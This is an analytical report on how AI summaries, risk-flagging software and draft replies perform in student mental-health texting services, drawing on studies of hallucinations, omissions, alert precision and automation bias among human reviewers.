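### Measured errors in summaries

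Researchers have counted errors more systematically in medical summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites hallucination rates (how often summaries make statements that the source doesn't support) from 1.47% to 61.6%.

The low figure matches the result in Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Doctors checked 450 AI-written notes of primary-care consultations sentence by sentence. They found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47%). They also judged that 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%) contained relevant information missing from the notes.

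The notes were worse than these percentages suggest. An average note had 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. The doctors classed 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but there were more than three times as many major omissions.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, found a similar pattern in seven commercial products that turn recorded consultations into notes. Actors performed eight consultations, including one about a panic attack. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors and 60% of the most severe ones. Psychosocial details, such as stress at work or a fear of dementia, were among the most common omissions. Leaving them out may matter more in a student's mental-health history, where they are usually the main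 subject.

Draper and colleagues also noticed that each product wrote summaries of about the same length for every consultation. An 11-minute conversation about diarrhoea got roughly as much space as a 5-minute one about headaches. A copilot that did this would have to leave out more as a student's history grew.

At UC San Diego, ten physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries, in which Kahl and colleagues counted 46 mentions of missing information but only five of hallucinations. The tool's token limit explains only some of the gaps. For example, one summary omitted that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, even though the tool had processed a note containing this information. The physicians may have missed other gaps because they were giving feedback, not checking every summary against the record.

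*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for such gaps. The program learned from 5,000 hospital admissions which sentences in a patient's record doctors tend to include in their own summaries. For a new patient, it selects the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include and uses a language model to check which ones the AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average of 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as meaningful omissions by at least one clinician, and the full number could be higher because they reviewed only ten. The check cost between 3 and 13 US cents per summary. A student service could use something similar, but it would need thousands of summaries written by people to train the program, which would also learn to miss what those people tend to overlook.

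Omissions may affect some people more than others. Social Work Today describes research on care records from an English local authority that found some models consistently understated women's health needs compared with men's.

*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* reports a more encouraging result from mental health. Experts checked a sample of summaries that Llama 3.3, a Meta model, had written from interviews about symptoms. They judged 93.3% to represent the interview fully, and none omitted a safety concern. However, 2.7% contained inventions that affected the symptom scores. Typically, the model had used phrases from the scoring guidance to say that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life, though the person interviewed had never said so. These inventions resemble the strangers in CAIA's graph but would be harder to notice because they sound clinically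 plausible. The low omission rate is probably due in part to the same guidance, which listed what to look for, and a model summarizing a teenager's texts about chemistry, her brother and a party would not have such a list.

All these figures come from models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may do better. People's summaries are also flawed. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors' notes had on average at least one error and four omissions. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases. A handover note that a coach writes at the end of a long evening could easily be worse than the copilot's, although the next coach can ask the person who wrote it what she meant.

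### Old facts and repeated guesses

A summary can also contain facts that are no longer true. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined AI summaries of 100 emergency visits and found two that gave an interim plan as the final one. One made it seem that the patient was still waiting for psychiatric recommendations, although the record showed that the patient was safe to go home. Students' lives also change quickly. A note from October that a student is "close to her friend Ana" may be painful to read in March if the friendship has ended. It helps to date every entry, as CAIA's history does.

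Details that the AI invents can do more damage. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that British social workers using AI transcription tools had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts in their records. Some spent a few minutes checking the AI's output and others spent hours. Some of the tools' mistakes may come from transcribing speech incorrectly, which can't happen with text messages. But if a false report of suicidal thoughts entered a student's history, every later coach might read her messages as those of someone in danger.

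In a rolling summary, a guess can turn into a stated fact. The first version might include "may be avoiding school because of bullying", the second "avoiding school because of bullying", and the third "a victim of bullying". A new coach might then ask about the bullies, and the student, who has never mentioned any, might wonder whether the coach has mixed her up with someone else. Source links to her messages would expose the mistake, but a link to the previous summary would appear to confirm it.

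Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but an experiment by Asgari and colleagues suggests that the worry is reasonable. They had the model break a consultation into separate facts and then write the note from those facts. A rolling summary also relies on extracts instead of the original conversation. The 25 notes written this way contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with four major hallucinations and 24 major omissions when the model wrote directly from the transcript. In the same project, better instructions reduced major omissions from 24 to ten.

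### A single missing sentence

Dani, a fictional eleventh-grader, has been texting a service since September. In October he sent a long message about his sleep, his mother and the suicide attempt he survived the year before. In the middle of it he wrote, "i always clean my whole room right before i do something bad, thats how my mom knew". In March he texts, "cleaned my entire room today, even under the bed lol".

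The coach on duty has never spoken to Dani. She reads in his summary that he attempted suicide last year, gets on better with his mother now, sleeps badly and decided in February to do more around the house. Each point is true and links to the right message. She takes him for a student with little energy who has finally managed a chore, so she congratulates him. The copilot's draft is also congratulatory, because the model wrote it from the same summary.

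With the October sentence in front of her, she would have known to ask Dani directly whether he was thinking about suicide, though he may only have been tidying his room.

She can't spot the problem from the summary because nothing in it is wrong. If it mentioned a sister Dani doesn't have, she could follow the link and catch the error, but there is no link for a fact that was left out. Lin and colleagues explain that finding an omission requires going through the source, deciding which facts matter and checking whether the summary covers them. A coach who did this would have to read the entire history, which the summary is meant to spare her. Checking a few old messages at random probably wouldn't help either, since she has no reason to choose October. The draft may even reassure her, because it looks like a second opinion although it is based on the same incomplete information. An automatic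 risk check that used only the new message would probably miss the danger too.

A clinician reading Dani's message in October might have recorded the sentence as a personal warning sign. But other details become important only because of something the student says months later, and a short summary can't keep them all. One possible remedy is to search the student's past messages. A search for texts similar to "cleaned my entire room" would probably find the October sentence, and the software could show it in Dani's words next to the new message. The search might still miss a warning he had phrased very differently.

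### Guidance that doesn't fit the student

A related weakness of retrieval is that similarity depends mostly on subject matter, so it can return guidance that doesn't fit the student. If a 13-year-old asks, "are you gonna tell my mom", a passage about confidentiality for adults may score almost as high as one about minors, even though the right answer is different. Sonar accepts both college students and 14-year-olds, and advice to move out of a hostile home might suit the former but is useless to the latter. Advice to see the school counsellor doesn't work in a school without one, and a British document may recommend a helpline that an American student can't call.

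A service can reduce these mistakes by labelling each passage with the ages, places and dates it applies to, and excluding unsuitable passages before the search. This works only if the service knows the student's age and location and somebody keeps the labels current. CAIA's separate collections for each organisation solve part of the problem, since an addiction service doesn't receive material chosen for family counselling. Researchers also do not appear to have measured how often responders get guidance meant for another age group or country.

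Even suitable guidance may be incomplete. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of language models' answers to mental-health questions, omissions were most common in answers about crisis and suicidality, affecting 59 of 163 (36.2%). The next-highest rate was 18.7%, for depression. Only 4.3% of the crisis answers contained hallucinations. The study didn't test answers given to responders from a service's own protocol, so a copilot with good documents may do better. But a coach who looked up the protocol because she didn't know it would be less likely to notice a missing step than one who already knew it.

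School counsellors who consult a chatbot may be better placed to judge its advice than coaches who use a copilot to answer students' texts. KMTV reported that Karla Sextro, a counsellor near Omaha, asked the University of Nebraska chatbot about a first-grade boy who refused to go to school. Much of the answer covered points she had already discussed with the boy's caregiver, so she could judge it against her own knowledge of the case. She could also go back to the caregiver before acting on the advice, whereas a coach answering a text late at night usually has only the student's messages and the copilot. Thang Tran, one of the chatbot's developers, said he doesn't know exactly what advice it gives counsellors about a particular student, and he considers consultation, supervision and follow-up necessary.

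## Risk flags and escalation to urgent help

The coach who congratulated Dani on cleaning his room might have stopped if the software had marked Dani's message as a possible warning. Risk-flagging software typically scores what a student writes for signs of suicide, self-harm, abuse or violence, and a high score raises a flag. The service may then escalate the conversation, passing it to urgent help such as a clinician, a guardian, the school or an emergency service.

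### How a score moves a message up the queue

The simplest scoring method is a word list, which flags any message containing a phrase such as "kill myself" or its abbreviation, "kms". This is fast and cheap to run, and anyone can see what triggered the flag. A classifier is more flexible. It learns from conversations labelled by experts, then estimates how likely a new one is to belong to a category such as "suicidal thoughts". A service can also use a general-purpose language model to judge the message, or start with a word list and have a model or a person read the messages it flags.

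Someone then has to choose the threshold, the score at which a flag appears. It makes sense to set a separate threshold for each danger, because different people need to know about a student who may be suicidal and a student whose stepfather hits her.

Scores can also decide who gets an answer first. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) suggests using them to prioritise cases on a German crisis chat for young people. A message scored 0.8 would then go ahead of one scored 0.1 that had arrived ten minutes earlier. This helps when the scores are right, but a student whose risk the software underrates waits longer than she would if messages were answered in order of arrival. Sonar doesn't appear to have published how it orders messages.

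### Why most alerts can be wrong

Sensitivity is the share of high-risk messages that the software flags. Specificity is the share of all other messages that it leaves unflagged. Coaches will be more aware of precision, also called positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

Suppose that students send 10,000 messages, of which 50 are high-risk, and that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 45 of the 50 high-risk messages and misses five. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950, which is about 498. The share of correct alerts is therefore

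45 / (45 + 498) ≈ 8%

About eleven out of twelve alerts are false, even though both of the software's headline figures are 90% or better. High-risk messages are so rare that a small error rate on the other messages produces far more alerts than the real cases do.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table below shows the case above. The other two rows use invented but plausible figures, and the last column assumes that a coach needs five minutes to reread the conversation behind each alert.

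| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | High-risk messages missed | False alarms | Correct alerts | Time to review alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 85% | 1 | about 1,493 | 3% | 128 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 5 | about 498 | 8% | 45 hours |
| High | 70% | 99% | 15 | about 100 | 26% | 11 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches ten more high-risk messages and adds about 40 false alarms for each one. Lowering it from middle to low catches only four more and adds about 250 false alarms for each. Whether the additional catches justify the false alarms depends largely on what an alert does. A service can tolerate many false alarms if an alert only prompts a coach to look again, at least until coaches stop taking alerts seriously, but even 100 may be too many if an alert triggers a text to a parent at midnight.

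### Accuracy in tests

Published accuracy figures are also easy to misread because real cases are rare. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide risk in text conversations, with 87.5% of alerts correct. The results for self-harm, abuse, neglect and violence towards others were similarly good. But about 14% of the test conversations concerned suicide. If the same filter screened the 10,000 messages above, of which only 0.5% are high-risk, about 18% of its suicide alerts would be correct.

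Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* by recording what research participants typed on their phones in messages, searches and notes. In one test, people labelled 171,468 entries from 22 participants aged 13 to 18 and found that 749 (0.44%) were related to suicide. A word list designed for teenagers caught 86% of these, and 57% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini also caught 86%, but only 36% of its flags were correct.

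The published rates imply a specificity of about 99.7% for the word list and 99.3% for the model. Although that difference is less than half a percentage point, the model raised more than twice as many false alarms. The researchers did not train the model on teenagers' language, and newer models may do better. The word list also did worse among 30 younger, lower-risk participants, for whom only 0.06% of entries were related to suicide. Students who contact a mental-health service are presumably more likely to mention suicide than those texting friends, so the share of messages related to suicide may be higher in student services than in either group.

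Even a correct flag often didn't point to an emergency. In a larger set of 8,247 flagged entries, staff judged that 53% were about suicide. They classed only about 14.5% of those, or roughly one in 13 of all flagged entries, as serious statements about the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Some of the others still deserved attention, such as messages from teenagers worried about a friend.

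Two tests have used conversations with counsellors from the German crisis chat. In the first, Thomas and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,011 sessions and tested it on 337 more. It missed about 1% of the suicidal sessions but was less accurate at judging how serious they were. It correctly categorised 72% of the sessions in which the young person had considered a method, intended to act or made an attempt. The test was easier than live use would be because the classifier could use the whole session, and the researchers had left out sessions too short to assess and balanced the test so that suicidal sessions made up about two-thirds of it.

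The second test had much worse results. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had the language model Mixtral-8x7B fill in a 16-item suicide-risk questionnaire for 100 girls and young women, based on their chats. It put only 31% of the very-high-risk cases in the right group with the best instructions, and 6% with the simplest. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because a very-high-risk case that the model rated "high" counted as an error. The model also made mistakes that no trained counsellor should make. In one case, it noted that the person had confirmed a plan for suicide and then concluded that she had expressed no current suicidal thoughts. Mixtral is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but they are a good reason to test a model on a service's own conversations before relying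 on it.

### Slang, dialect and other languages

Jokes and exaggeration made up about a fifth of the suicide-related entries that Bloom and colleagues examined. "Missed the bus kms" and "thinking about kms" both use the abbreviation for "kill myself", and GPT-4o mini was poor at telling such messages apart. When the researchers asked it to pick out serious, current statements about the writer, it found 65% of them, and only 34% of the statements it picked fit that description. A coach who has texted with the student for months has a better chance of recognising her sense of humour. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour joked about suicide about as often as those without one, so joking alone wasn't a useful sign of that history, but the researchers caution that a joke may sometimes signal vulnerability.

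Their word list also flagged language from girls, White participants, younger adolescents, and sexual and gender minorities at higher rates. The researchers couldn't tell whether these groups wrote differently or the list fitted some teenagers' language better than others'. If the list included less of the slang that Black teenagers use, for example, it would miss more of their warning signs and make them look safer than they were. Accuracy by dialect therefore matters, but nobody seems to have published it for a student texting service.

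There is slightly more evidence on other languages. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested a method on adolescents' speech transcribed into Chinese, and notes that most earlier systems needed separate data and training for each language. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found it feasible to sort transcripts into two levels of risk with language models, but the models had difficulty telling milder suicidal thoughts from high-risk ones. Both studies started from speech, so neither shows how well software would handle a student who switches languages in the middle of a text message.

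### Warnings spread over many messages

An explicit statement such as "I'm going to kill myself tonight" needs little context, but many warnings are less direct. Common Sense Media gives the example of a teenager who mentions rapid weight loss, stomach pain after eating, a target weight she can't stop thinking about and red marks on her knuckles. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest bulimia, an eating disorder in which people may make themselves vomit. When testers described signs like these to Wysa, a chatbot app sold directly to the public, it started its crisis procedure only after one of them named a laxative.

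Software that scores each message separately can miss a student whose messages together suggest serious danger. Suppose that one student in 200 is in serious danger, and that a student sends four messages, each containing a different hint that is four times as common among students in danger as among the rest. One hint raises the probability of danger from 0.5% to about 2%, which is too low for most thresholds. If the hints are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four, and all four together raise the probability to about 56%. Software that scores the messages separately would give four scores of about 2% and raise no flag. Real hints tend to occur together for ordinary reasons too, so the true probability would be lower than 56%, but it could still be well above 2%.

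Giving the software more of the conversation is the obvious remedy, but it can be hard to do well. In the Mixtral test, the very-high-risk clients had typically sent hundreds of messages. The system retrieved no more than five excerpts of about 500 tokens each when it answered a question, so it could easily have missed a hint of risk elsewhere in the conversation. A longer history also contains more false leads. *In their own words*, a study of five adolescents who went to hospital in a suicidal crisis, found that four used more suicide-related and negative language in the ten days beforehand, but they had also written in similar ways when they weren't in acute danger.

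*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, concludes that chatbots in simulated conversations often miss indirect language and signs of risk spread over several messages. It found almost no research on how well consumer chatbots detect risk in real conversations. A copilot has an advantage because a coach also reads the messages, but she may read them differently when the copilot hasn't flagged a risk.

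In the invented case, the software leaves about 9,458 messages unflagged, and only five of them are high-risk. A coach who assumes that an unflagged message is safe will be right about 1,890 times for every time she is wrong, so she could work for months without a reason to doubt the software. Yet the five missed messages are likely to be indirect, the kind where her own reading is most needed. Failing to act on one because the software did not flag it is an omission error. A low-risk label may be worse than no label, because it gives her a reason to move on.

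### Who hears about an alert

At Sonar, a flag goes to the coach, who can bring in a licensed clinician. If the situation looks like a crisis, staff keep texting with the student while they notify the school and phone an emergency contact, usually the parent or guardian in the school's records. If they can't reach anyone, they notify the local authorities. A person decides whether to call home and can choose not to if calling might put the student in danger.

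Sonar told Common Sense Media that it had escalated 33% of its users to "additional support", a phrase that could cover anything from a suggestion to see the school counsellor to an emergency call.

On Alongside, the chatbot first asks its structured questions and tells the student that the counsellor will receive the answers but not the earlier chat. The student can add a message. The counsellor gets a text with a link to the details, and the chatbot stays in the conversation.

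Both arrangements rely on an adult who is awake. According to Sonar, 77% of its young users text late at night or early in the morning. Bloom and colleagues found that entries made between midnight and 6 a.m. were the most likely to be about suicide. An alert sent to a school overnight may go unread until morning, so Common Sense Media advises parents to ask who receives alerts after hours.

### What the May 2026 assessment found

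Common Sense Media carried out its assessment with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab between 15 January and 29 April 2026. Five researchers and evaluators had more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps, covering 13 conditions and concerns, including depression, eating disorders, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. They posed as users aged 8 to 15 and began with everyday problems before moving to serious ones. Some test users disclosed a problem at once, others revealed it gradually, and some took it back. The psychiatrists reviewed every transcript.

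Two of the apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores around the end of testing, so the assessors rated only the other three. The ratings describe risk, so "minimal" is better than "low".

| Category | Sonar | Alongside | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Keep kids and teens safe | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Be effective | Low | Low | High |
| Prioritize fairness | Minimal | Low | High |
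| Put people first | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Support human connection | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Be trustworthy | Low | Low | High |
| Use data responsibly | Minimal | Minimal | High |
| Be transparent and accountable | Low | Low | Unacceptable |

The crisis response was the best result. When a tester simulated symptoms of an eating disorder or psychosis on Sonar, a staff member phoned the account's emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The coach also told the tester that this was happening. After simulated crises on all three Alongside test accounts, a real person followed up with the guardian and the school.

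The evidence for the 15-minute figure is stronger for Sonar than for Alongside. The assessment's summary and a press release, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), give the figure for both services, but the detailed findings give it only for Sonar. Neither of the two Sonar crises described in those findings involved suicide. Testers saw only the coach's messages, so they couldn't tell whether the AI had flagged the danger or the coach had noticed it unaided.

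More worryingly, Alongside's system labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None" on the dashboard that school counsellors use. Elsewhere, the assessment describes what seems to be the same case more vaguely, as a "clinically significant" alert. A counsellor could still have read the student's words, but the label would have suggested that the case was not urgent. The system was also inconsistent in alerting schools to possible eating disorders. An Alongside director told Prothero (2026), in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*, that the company had already implemented the assessment's recommendations, including a better procedure for eating disorders. The assessors had not confirmed the eating-disorder changes when they published.

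The assessment calls the quick human response "the standard every product in this space should be held to". SecondMuse, whose programme has supported Sonar, presents the quotation as a description of Sonar, and Sonar's chief executive didn't correct this in the interview. The mistake is understandable, since the assessment elsewhere tells schools to judge products against "the standard set by Sonar and Alongside". But the quotation sets a requirement for how products respond to a crisis. Sonar could fail to meet it next year, and a school would want to know if it did.

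A few simulations can show that a service is able to respond well, but not how often it does. The assessors used one account for Sonar and three for Alongside, and they didn't measure long-term outcomes. Some of their information about staffing and training came from the companies. They disclose that philanthropy and industry fund their institute, including makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, but say companies have no influence over the tests, scores or publication. The harsh rating for Wysa and the criticism of Alongside make it hard to dismiss the work as advertising, though readers could judge better if the disclosure named the funders.

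### Reports of abuse and the cost of false alarms

Suspected abuse needs a different response from suicide risk. In the United States, state laws require people in certain jobs, typically including teachers and school counsellors, to report suspected child abuse or neglect to the authorities. This duty, known as mandated reporting, generally requires only a reasonable suspicion, not proof. In the most serious Alongside simulation, the person who followed up began the mandated reporting procedure.

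The usual call home can endanger a student who reports abuse by a parent. A father who hits his daughter may also be her emergency contact in the school's records. If she writes about the abuse, software that sends every alert to that contact could warn him before anyone has protected her. Sonar's approach is safer here, provided the coach recognises abuse in a student's messages.

Some reports are false. Brittani Phillips, a Florida counsellor who receives Alongside's alerts, told EdSurge that middle-school boys sometimes type things like "my uncle touches me" to see whether anyone will follow up. She can often talk to the boy at school the next day. A coach in another state who knows him only through texts would find it much harder to tell whether he was joking, and the consequences of being wrong are severe.

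False alarms also harm students. A police officer at the door at night can frighten a family, and a student who was only complaining about homework may never text the service again. An alert that passes on too much of a conversation could also out a student who was in no danger, because some states require school staff to tell parents when a student discloses their sexual or gender identity. Phillips says the other monitoring tools her district has used steered students towards discipline, and she prefers Alongside because it points them towards help.

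The number of these harms depends on who checks the alert first. At Sonar, most of the 498 false alarms in the invented case would take a coach a few minutes each, and the students would never know. Alongside says it now sends possible eating-disorder alerts to schools without waiting for its own staff to review them. That saves time in a real emergency, but more false alarms will reach the counsellor. Nobody seems to have counted how often a false alert from a student texting service leads to a police visit.

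Students may also change what they write. Bloom and colleagues note that teenagers who know about monitoring use coded spellings such as "sewerslide" for suicide, and may move to less monitored places or stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. If a false alarm brings the police to one student's house, her friends may learn to avoid the words that triggered it, and the software will be less likely to detect when one of them is in danger.

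## Why human review misses errors

When the risk software fails to flag a message like Dani's, the coach can still catch the danger while checking the draft reply. Nobody checks the reply after her, so a service that promises human approval depends on how well people review drafts. Doctors reviewed drafts badly in the experiment that most closely resembles the coach's task.

### Doctors with faulty drafts

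In an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts answering common patient messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

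Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, at least another 20% edited the draft but still sent the mistake. This is reason for some scepticism when a service cites its edit rate as proof of careful review.

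The study included only twenty doctors, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. The figures don't show how many of the same dangers the doctors would have missed if they had written the replies themselves. Coaches might do worse because they have less clinical training, or better if they know the student well.

Hospitals knew early on that someone would have to check the drafts. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that 7% of a language model's replies to patients would have been unsafe to send unedited. Mass General Brigham's announcement of the study, *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, called for a "doctor in the loop". Models have improved since, but Biro's results raise the question of how much the doctor's review helps.

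There seems to be no published test of automation bias in counsellors, coaches or crisis-line volunteers. Even *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review written for psychologists, illustrates the bias with a trial of physicians.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Suppose a student asks whether her coach will tell anyone that she has been cutting herself. The copilot drafts the reply "This stays between us", and the coach sends it despite knowing that the service may have to call the student's mother. Acting on a wrong suggestion in this way is called a commission error. Researchers can study such errors fairly easily by planting bad advice and counting how often people take it.

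*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan of how errors in AI recommendations affect doctors' diagnoses. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and that the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

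The effect of a single bad recommendation was probably larger than the overall gap, because the 73.3% average also includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the average for the faulty cases was about 62%, which is 23 points below the other group. The doctors could also choose whether to look at the AI's advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

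However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap is due to the good advice helping one group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also had a baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, so wrong advice can be worse than none.

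The same thing happened in education. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions and some without. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who didn't. Among those who saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and members of the public on 75.5%.

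Expertise helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sonar's coaches may be closer to the inexperienced radiologists, though some come from crisis lines.

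### Missing what the draft leaves out

A student writes, "cant sleep at all lately. grandmas pills help tho". The copilot's draft reply offers sympathy and a tip to put the phone away an hour before bed. If the coach sends it without asking about the pills, she makes an omission error.

Two of the faulty drafts in Biro's experiment worked this way. The reply about the sick child gave generic advice on stomach viruses, which would have been reasonable if the child had had one. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed that the reply did not address the signs of ketoacidosis.

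Omission errors are probably harder to catch than commission errors. A coach who reads "This stays between us" only has to recognise that the sentence is false. Nothing in the text prompts her to notice the missing question about the pills or the missing sentence in Dani's summary. Most of the experiments described here planted wrong answers, so they may underestimate the problem for a service whose worst drafts are pleasant but incomplete.

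### Staying close to the first wording

Josie's coach might edit the draft about chemistry before sending it, by shortening it, replacing the melting-face emoji and asking which topics were on the test. Despite this work, her reply would still be about chemistry because the draft was. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Reviewers can adopt an AI's error even after writing a better answer themselves. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people wrote a reply, saw an AI suggestion that was sometimes false, and then wrote a final version. One participant correctly wrote that they did not have the information, but then saw the AI's suggestion, "Yes, you have to", and built the final answer on it. They never pressed the copy button, so a log of copied drafts would not have shown the AI's influence. At least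 half of the participants never used a false suggestion.

Having responders decide what they think before they see the draft doesn't fully protect them either, though it seems sensible. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer multiple-choice questions on their own. The doctors then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the doctor gave up the correct answer.

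The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. These are small numbers, and the wrong answers with convincing sources may have come from harder questions. Still, the result is a concern for copilots that link their summaries to a student's messages. A coach who follows a link from "has more energy lately" to Dani's text about cleaning his room will see that the message exists, and may feel that she has also checked the interpretation.

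### Mistaking good prose for good judgement

Readers often check a colleague's note more carefully if it is full of typos and half-finished sentences, because these suggest that she was in a hurry. Text from language models seldom has such warning signs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that current models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and that people mistake this polish for reliability. Sarah Preum, who helped to lead a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care staff, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one" (quoted in *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*).

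In a student service, the equivalent is a draft that sounds like a good counsellor. If a girl with an eating disorder writes that she has finally stuck to her plan all week, the copilot might suggest, "It takes real strength to keep going when everything feels out of control, and you should be proud of that." The reply is warm and well written, but it praises her for starving herself. The coach would probably stop at a clumsier version, such as "good job on the diet".

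The evidence for this cause is thinner than for the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but found no studies that tested it directly. *AI Knows Best?* offers a hint, in that tutors generally followed wrong suggestions less than the general public did, but the groups did not differ significantly when the AI's explanation consisted only of written reasoning.

Counsellors report different levels of trust in AI advice. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes a study in which more than 90 novice counsellors practised on simulated clients. After reading the AI's alternative reply, one said, "I questioned myself since the AI's were more well-rounded." That doubt was useful if the AI's reply was better, which it may well have been. But some of the more experienced participants rejected the AI's advice as inappropriate for high-risk cases,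 and one called its empathic responses "a little scary".

### When nearly every draft is fine

People find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. Researchers call the resulting loss of attention vigilance decrement, and Biro and colleagues suggest that it may explain part of their result, since most of the drafts were fine. But four of their 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. A student service would hope for a much lower rate, which would make it even harder for its coaches to stay attentive.

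Coaches also get little feedback. If a coach sends a bad reply, the student may answer "ok thanks" and stop texting, and the coach may never learn that anything was wrong. After a few months, the drafts will seem trustworthy to her, partly because she doesn't know about the errors she missed.

This could cancel out improvements in the software. The number of bad replies that reach students is

bad replies = drafts × share seriously wrong × share of errors missed

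In a hypothetical service, coaches review 1,000 AI drafts, of which 2% are seriously wrong. If they miss 40% of the errors, they send 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 8 bad replies. The vendor then improves the model until only 1% of drafts are seriously wrong. If the coaches relax and miss 80% of the errors, they still send 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 8 bad replies. The vendor can truthfully say it has halved the error rate, but students receive just as many bad replies. The coaches now catch 2 errors instead of 12, so they have even less reason to be suspicious.

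An error rate of eight bad replies per 1,000 adds up for students who text for months. A student who gets 200 replies in a school year would receive 1.6 bad ones on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting at least one would be about 80%.

Nobody has shown that coaches' attention would fall this much, and a trial with pathologists gives some reason to doubt it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. By the researchers' strict definition, adopting a wrong prediction harmed 12 readings, one for every ten wrong predictions. So experts can stay alert even when errors are rare. But the pathologists had the tissue image in front of them, whereas a coach has to infer most of a student's situation from a few lines of text.

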